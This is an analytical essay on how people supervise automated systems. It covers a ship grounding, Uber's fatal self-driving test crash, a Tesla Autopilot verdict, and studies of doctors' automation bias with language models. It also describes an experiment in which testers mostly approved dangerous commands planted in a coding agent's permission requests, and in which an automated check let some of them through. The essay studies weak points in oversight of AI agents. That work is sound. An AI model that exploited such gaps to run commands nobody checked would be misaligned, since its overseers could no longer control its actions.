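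The National Transportation Safety Board asked Raytheon for alarms that continue until someone silences them. It asked STN Atlas for systems that compare several independent receivers and alert the crew to changes of mode, and it asked the standards bodies to provide an explicit label for dead-reckoned positions. It told the cruise line to train its officers formally and have them use more than one source of position. By then, STN Atlas had begun to change its software and to make sure that nobody connected its systems to receivers capable of dead reckoning.

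Critics have attacked the NTSB's report from opposite sides. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* criticizes the report's analysis for ending with automation and almost ignoring basic seamanship, but this overlooks the findings about the buoys and the lookouts. Lützhöft and Dekker object that the NTSB cited research showing that people monitor automation badly and then faulted the officers for doing so. They prefer to ask why each action made sense to the person at the time. That approach works well for the letters on the receiver, which three officers missed. But if it were applied to every action, nothing would count as a lapse, not even the false report about the buoy.

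The NTSB also recommended failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out what would happen if each part of a system failed. It thought such an analysis would probably have exposed the weaknesses of this bridge. That is plausible, since the accident began with a broken part, but the engineers would have had to examine the receiver and autopilot together. Raytheon, analysing only its receiver, could have concluded that a lost signal was safe because the receiver marked its data as invalid. STN Atlas could have concluded the same about its autopilot because blank data would trigger a warning. The NTSB therefore wanted the analysis repeated, where necessary, once the shipbuilder had chosen every connected device.

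## The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber, the ride-hailing company, had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with sensors and software that drove it along mapped routes. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She had less than six seconds to notice the danger, whereas the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had 33 hours to notice their error. She spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down, and records show that her phone was streaming a television programme.

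### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the car's data and on video of the road and the operator. According to the report, the sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal assigned to its class. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary.

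The software changed its classification of Herzberg many times. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and predicted its path as if the object had just appeared.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
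| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer round; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the delay ends and an alarm sounds |
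| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Impact at 39 miles an hour |

A much simpler prediction, that Herzberg would keep walking in the same direction at the same pace, would have worked. When the sensors first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the central reservation. Over the next 1.7 seconds she walked roughly another 10 feet and entered the left lane, which was 13.6 feet wide. At that pace she would reach the car's lane a little over two seconds later, and she did. The software could therefore have predicted the collision 3.9 seconds ahead, when the car was 243 feet away. Even within the limit Uber set on the software's braking, the car could have stopped in about 140 feet.

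Uber's engineers had also never programmed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

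### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 70 per cent of the acceleration of gravity, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second. This gave it time to check that the hazard was real, and gave the operator time to take over, though no alarm alerted her. If the hazard remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

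The one-second delay probably made only a modest difference by that point. Given the recorded speeds, a car that had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 miles an hour, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have used up most of that time.

Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system switched on, the car braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the encounter on a closed course with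 a dummy, and the Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### A reason for each decision

Uber delayed braking because its software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. Other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the crash. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms, but they show the kind of crash that sudden braking could cause.

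The Volvo's emergency braking used radar on the same frequencies as Uber's radar, and the two could have interfered with each other. The brakes also had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from Volvo's system and Uber's. Uber therefore had Volvo's system switch off whenever Uber's software was driving and come back on when a person drove by hand. As a result, the car lacked this backup when the operator had nothing to do but watch.

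Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, gave both jobs to one person and used the freed staff to run more cars. The remaining operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to touch the tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people per car.

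Each of these decisions left more for the operator to do. The software could delay braking because she was expected to brake, and Volvo's system could be off because she and the software were supposed to be monitoring the road. Uber's rules let her supervise the car for four and a half hours before a required break, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. Bainbridge had doubted that anyone could watch effectively for much more than half an hour. Uber later acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operators' work would be, according to Streetsblog USA.

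The operator was most needed when the software had misjudged a situation, but the software could not warn her of an error it had not detected. A system that classifies a pedestrian as a vehicle in the next lane will drive on as smoothly as if the road were clear. The operator had travelled this route 73 times with the software driving, and smooth driving had nearly always meant nothing was wrong.

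About 19 minutes before the crash, an alarm signalled that the software was handing over control, and the operator took the wheel three seconds later. The alarm for the crash itself sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first detected the emergency, would have come too late for someone who needed three seconds. To be useful, a warning would have had to indicate that the software could not consistently classify what it had detected, which was true for more than four seconds.

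### The phone and the cameras

The operator's phone account streamed a television programme from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59, a minute after the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on an earlier lap, on the same stretch of road.

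She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said that she had been listening to the programme on her personal phone and reading work messages on a company phone. The camera did not show which device she was looking at. If the lawyers were right, Uber's own messages had distracted her from the road, though its rules forbade using a phone while driving.

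An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. The streetlights lit the crossing well enough, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking, even allowing for drivers' tendency not to look far beyond their own lane in a bend.

Uber could check what its operators were doing, because every test car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat. Supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. With so few checks, the true number was probably higher, and managers had good reason to suspect a general problem. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash,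 and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched her recordings. She had received a reward for good performance in the last quarter of 2017.

### Complacency or plain neglect

An operator who streams a programme through a whole trip hardly resembles the diligent one in Hendrycks's example. A camera filmed her putting a phone in the console about 15 minutes before she set off, so her attention did not simply fade during the drive. She was also clearly required to watch the road and did not, which makes this a failure by Leveson's definition.

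The example could still describe how she came to do it. An operator might watch the road closely on the first few laps, find that nothing happens, glance at a phone on the tenth and be following a programme by the seventieth. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, took this view in a statement attached to the report, citing her 73 successful trips and blaming "Automation complacency!" But 73 trips without a crash do not show when the habit began. Recordings from her first weeks alone in the car would show whether she was careful at first and then drifted, or had never watched the road properly.

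The NTSB concluded that the operator's long distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". If her behaviour was typical, Uber should have expected it and planned for it, so the NTSB could fault the company for having no effective measures against it. The phrase is open to Dekker and Hollnagel's objection, because the evidence that she was complacent is mainly that she was distracted. But Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones, so the argument that it should have expected distraction doesn't depend on the concept of complacency.

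The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. She had come from a central reservation where decorative brickwork looked like a path, although signs there prohibited crossing. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

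The NTSB's own evidence supports another order as well as it supports this one, which suggests that the operator mattered most. Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had been attentive, or if Volvo's braking had been switched on, even with the same inattentive operator. As far as anyone knows, the software did what its designers intended. It reported no faults, and it suppressed the brakes and sounded the alarm when it was meant to. Only the operator had plainly failed, so repairing a broken part would not have changed the outcome.

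### Who answered for it

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, so no civil jury considered how to divide the fault. In March 2019 the prosecutor of Yavapai County, who handled the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a road safety campaign, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

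The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, even after having had little control over what the machine did. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it. Elish's main cases were Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a situation they did not understand.

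Defenders of the prosecution can reply that Vasquez had a lot of control. Touching the brake or the wheel would have disengaged the software at once. Uber had trained her, told her not to use a phone and given her the job of watching the road. She was also the only person able to protect someone who had never agreed to take part in a test. If a duty this clear carried no responsibility, a company could not safely give anyone the job of supervising a machine.

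That reply is right about Vasquez, but it leaves the difference in treatment unexplained. People at Uber had decided to switch off the Volvo's braking, put one person in each car and leave the recordings mostly unwatched. They had weeks or months to consider these decisions, whereas Vasquez had seconds to prevent the collision. Prosecutors may have had a sound legal reason for the distinction, because it is much easier to show that one person ignored the road than that an organisation's choices were criminal. But this is close to Elish's point, because the person nearest to the accident is also the easiest to charge. Elish's term fits what happened to Uber's share of the blame better than it fits Vasquez's own. The same problem arises wherever the law puts a person in charge of checking an AI system.

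### A jury divides the fault

A criminal court decides whether a defendant is guilty, but a civil jury can divide fault among the parties by percentage. A federal jury in Miami did this in August 2025 for a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead but requires the driver to supervise. As in Tempe, the person who died was a bystander. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

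In April 2019 George McGee dropped his phone while driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

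The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Tesla's share of that was $19.5 million. Tesla also owed Angulo $23.1 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported that McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs.

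McGee's process model was central to the case. He admitted that he had not been driving safely, but testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that, given this testimony, McGee was not automatically the only one responsible (Stempel, 2025). She also allowed the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately, partly because they might have trouble finding information about Autopilot's risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

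The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three features. One would have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, another would have used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and the third would have braked for obstacles outside the car's lane. Uber's test car had a version of each. Its software worked only on mapped routes, but these included the road where Herzberg crossed. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. The Volvo could brake for pedestrians, but Uber had disabled the braking. A list of a car's safety features is therefore little help in judging how safe it is unless someone also checks how the company uses them.

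Several business groups took Tesla's side in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They argue that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, and that everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous. They add that a company will hesitate to offer one safety feature if a jury can punish it for leaving out others. They are right that cameras for monitoring drivers were not standard in 2019, but General Motors had sold a car with one since 2017.

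Tesla's best argument is that the driver was pressing the accelerator, so he had not left the car's speed to the machine. But the groups treat distraction as the same danger with or without Autopilot. If drivers look away more because they think the car will cope, the maker has helped to cause some of the distraction it blames on them. McGee's testimony suggests that this happened, though he had killed someone and so had a reason to share the blame. The jury's division of blame was reasonable given that evidence, although nobody could derive the exact figures from it.

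Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported. That limit would be about $128 million. The court had not ruled by August 2026. According to Carscoops, Tesla usually wins such cases or settles them before a verdict. In September 2026 it settled another lawsuit over a death involving Autopilot. Juries have therefore had few chances to divide the fault.

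### Monitoring the person who monitors

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after Herzberg's death and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. It fixed the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking commands took priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the brakes act faster and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a version of this software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

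Each car again carried two people. The one in the driver's seat only watched the road, for at most four hours a shift, with a break after two. The other took notes and acted as a second monitor. Skitka's experiment with pairs gives some reason to doubt the value of a second monitor, but the presence of a colleague who could report them would also deter most people from streaming a programme for 40 minutes.

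A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. If Vasquez's car had chimed after three seconds, the chime would have come three seconds before impact, because her last glance away began six seconds before it. She would have had to brake within about one second to stop in time, which is possible but unlikely. But the chime would also have sounded seven times in the preceding three minutes, and many times on earlier trips if she had behaved the same way. The system's main benefit would probably have come weeks before the crash, from the reports to her supervisor.

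This kind of supervision appears to change how people drive. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski (2011) studied two American trucking companies whose lorries carried cameras that recorded risky events such as hard braking. Managers could not see the recordings for the first four weeks, but for the next 13 they could, and they coached drivers about what they saw. The rate of recorded events fell by 37 per cent at one company and 52 per cent at the other. The study had no separate control group. The drivers were also steering and braking for themselves, so the study does not show that coaching works equally well on someone who only has to watch.

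In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had volunteers supervise a car that drove itself very reliably behind another car on a test track. After 30 minutes the car in front swerved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag in the lane, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 still hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. A camera that tracked only their eyes would have recorded them as attentive until they crashed. Some of them had been told explicitly what the system could not do. The drivers who crashed had apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle, as McGee said he had expected of Autopilot.

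## Doctors and software users who check the work of AI

Many people now supervise AI from a desk. A doctor reads a diagnosis suggested by a language model, or a programmer decides whether an AI agent may run a command. They usually have more time than a driver, and the output stays on the screen while they think, but that doesn't guarantee a careful check. AHRQ, the US government's health care quality agency, calls the idea that people review AI output effectively and consistently "an assumption that does not always hold true".

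### When a language model gives wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions.

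Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice was the same, the doctors given flawed advice must have been right about 29 percentage points less often on the other three.

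Some of that loss may be ordinary error rather than automation bias. The trial had no group without AI, so a doctor who ignored a wrong suggestion and then made a mistake of their own counts the same as one who believed it. About 70 per cent of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Researchers need to know what each doctor would have answered alone to tell the two apart. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI system's answers, with its cited sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

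In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. Physicians resisted the AI's wrong answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported it, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The physicians who gave in after seeing apparent support were paying attention, but the evidence they looked at misled them. The citations were not assigned at random, though, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible.

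How common automation bias appears depends on the denominator researchers use. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction in only 0.6 per cent of 5,264 observations. But they could have adopted an AI error only in the 120 observations where the AI was wrong. They did so, and became less accurate as a result, in 12 of those, or 10 per cent.

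In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a sample. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's incorrect one. They changed a wrong judgement to a right one only 29 times. Time pressure did not make changes from right to wrong more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

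Other trials have compared doctors who use AI with the AI alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied 70 US doctors working on written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group scored 75 per cent with ordinary reference sources and 82 per cent after seeing the AI's view. Another group saw the AI's view first and scored 85 per cent. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in earlier trials, too, doctors with AI often did better than doctors without it, but not reliably better than the AI alone. Skitka's students had also added little to their machine's score.

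In Everett's trial, doctors who answered first were supposed to paste their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's own 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A doctor might take such agreement as confirmation, much as the master of the *Royal Majesty* checked a chart against a radar map that used the same receiver.

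### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Bainbridge also worried about what operators could still do once they had to work without the machine. Doctors can test this on real patients during colonoscopies, in which they guide a camera through the bowel and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

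At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marked possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

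Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find such a fall in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma, so the Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

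| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better while the AI was on. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The results are consistent with a modest loss among the experienced doctors, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

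Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, it looks more like complacency than lost skill. In three months, doctors are probably more likely to get used to waiting for a mark on the screen than to forget something they have practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A hospital whose AI is sometimes unavailable would still have reason to worry, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would be switching between working with AI and without it.

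AI may not have caused the whole Polish decline. The detection rate with the AI on was 25.3 per cent, which was also lower than before the tool arrived, though not significantly. Both rates would have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The mix of patients probably changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations also nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The decline remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

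The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues later described their study as "hypothesis-generating", which seems right. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* contrasts a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues with the Polish one. Detection without AI did not decline at the single centre they studied. However, some of the researchers had developed the AI system. Doctors may also have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial also reports that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors in the Polish study were experienced.

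It is unclear whether doctors who train with AI learn the skill at all. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors.

### How a team can improve while its people look less carefully

The largest trial of AI in screening had a good result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading breast X-rays in Sweden. In the standard method, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, according to Lund University, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*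 reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group.

Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that false alarms were equally rare. Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

A cancer counts as missed in these percentages if it came to light between one screening and the next. According to HealthDay (2026), there were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Together with the detection percentages, these rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding extra cancers, and only a little from fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have grown so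 slowly that the next screening would have found them in time. The difference in interval cancers is about 82 women against 93, which could easily be chance. The trial met its goal of showing that AI did not make interval cancers more common.

It did not establish that the radiologists looked as carefully as before. Suppose that two radiologists find 74 of 100 cancers without AI. The AI marks 70, including 15 that the radiologists would have overlooked. They would have found the other 55 marked cancers anyway, along with 19 of the 30 unmarked ones. If they accept every correct mark but check the rest of each scan less carefully, they might find only 10 of the unmarked cancers. The total still rises from 74 to 80, but nine women receive the all-clear even though the radiologists would have found their cancers without AI.

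A health service may reasonably accept that exchange, since 15 other women gain. A loss of skill need not cancel the benefit either. If the same radiologists, once used to AI, found only 68 of every 100 cancers with the AI off, it would have to be off half the time before their average fell back to 74. A fault that affects many scans in the same way is more dangerous. If a software update made the AI overlook one kind of tumour, the AI would miss it in every hospital that installed the update, while the radiologists were looking less carefully at anything the AI hadn't marked.

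A deployment is safer if fewer patients come to harm with the AI than without it, and the comparison must use doctors whose habits the AI has not changed. In the Polish figures, detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than on AI-free days in the same period, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy because the doctors in the comparison group also used AI on other patients.

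Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning whole hospitals to work with or without AI and following patients for several years. That would show whether the average patient was safer with AI, but not how doctors cope when the AI is wrong or absent, so hospitals should test those separately. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, ask hospitals to record performance with and without AI as two separate indicators. Planting errors in the AI's output would be a useful third test, since real errors may be too rare to count.

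### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run a test of that kind on software users. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. By default it used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

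Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That rate alone does not show that users are inattentive, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, but they may also reject it because they want something different, not because they think it is dangerous.

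In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

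The testers could have added little to the automated check. They had refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the commands that it blocked. If their errors had been independent of the machine's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They had been working without the check, so reliance on it cannot explain why they did worse on the commands that it missed.

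The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so real users may do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its data from real use are weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode.

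Experienced users approve less by hand but interrupt more often. Another Anthropic study, published in February 2026, found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, as The Decoder reported. After 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent, according to the summary site jc-aiwiki. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it for about ten sessions.

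Experienced users therefore seem to check differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when they dislike what they see. The British railway signallers supervised their trains similarly. Part of the change may come from settings, because the product originally required approval for every action and users had to turn that off. Anthropic acknowledged this in a passage that The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted. People who complete 750 sessions are also likely to be those the product had served well. An interruption may correct a misunderstanding or add a new idea, so the number of interruptions doesn't show whether experienced users stop more dangerous actions than beginners do.

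### Designs that help the checker

Anthropic's remedy was to ask people less often. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which an automated check allows commands it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. When a command is blocked, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. This should leave users with fewer and more important decisions, although nobody has shown that they make those decisions well. Nobody reviews the dangerous commands that the automated check allows. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

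A warning can also direct attention to the cases that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. Half of ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate errors. Some doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, next to each suggestion, a coloured traffic light with a score based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the suggestions alone.

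The trial tested both aids together, so some of the improvement may have come from the aid other than the traffic light. The light works only when the other models detect the mistake. They may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted but make the same mistakes that language models make on their own. Still, a light that changes from case to case gives a doctor more to act on than a constant reminder like Skitka's "Verify".

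Explanations have had mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy. Radiologists followed the list's top diagnosis at least 63 per cent of the time when it was wrong, but followed a wrong diagnosis only 30 per cent of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning.

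Part of the advantage came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 65 per cent when it ranked five diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer made a significant difference, although excluding the other cases also made a difference much less likely to appear. The dermatologists in Chanda's study had shown how persuasive a wrong answer can be when evidence seems to support it. *AI Consilium* describes another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not protect doctors from a systematically biased AI.

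The way doctors and AI work together can also matter. In an earlier trial, ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues reused that trial's cases with a version of GPT-4 that set out where it and the doctor disagreed, and scores rose. Doctors did better on final diagnoses and next steps when the AI answered first, though one might expect people to think more independently before they see a machine's answer. The doctors who answered first may have received weaker advice because the AI had already seen their answers.

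Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, much as Bainbridge had suggested for plant operators. This is sensible, but the Polish doctors already worked without AI on some days and their detection rate still fell, so such practice may preserve a skill without restoring the habit of using it fully.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act relies on human checkers for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess whether someone should get credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override that output and stop the system. It also names automation bias, and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output. For systems that identify people remotely by their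 faces or other bodily features, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

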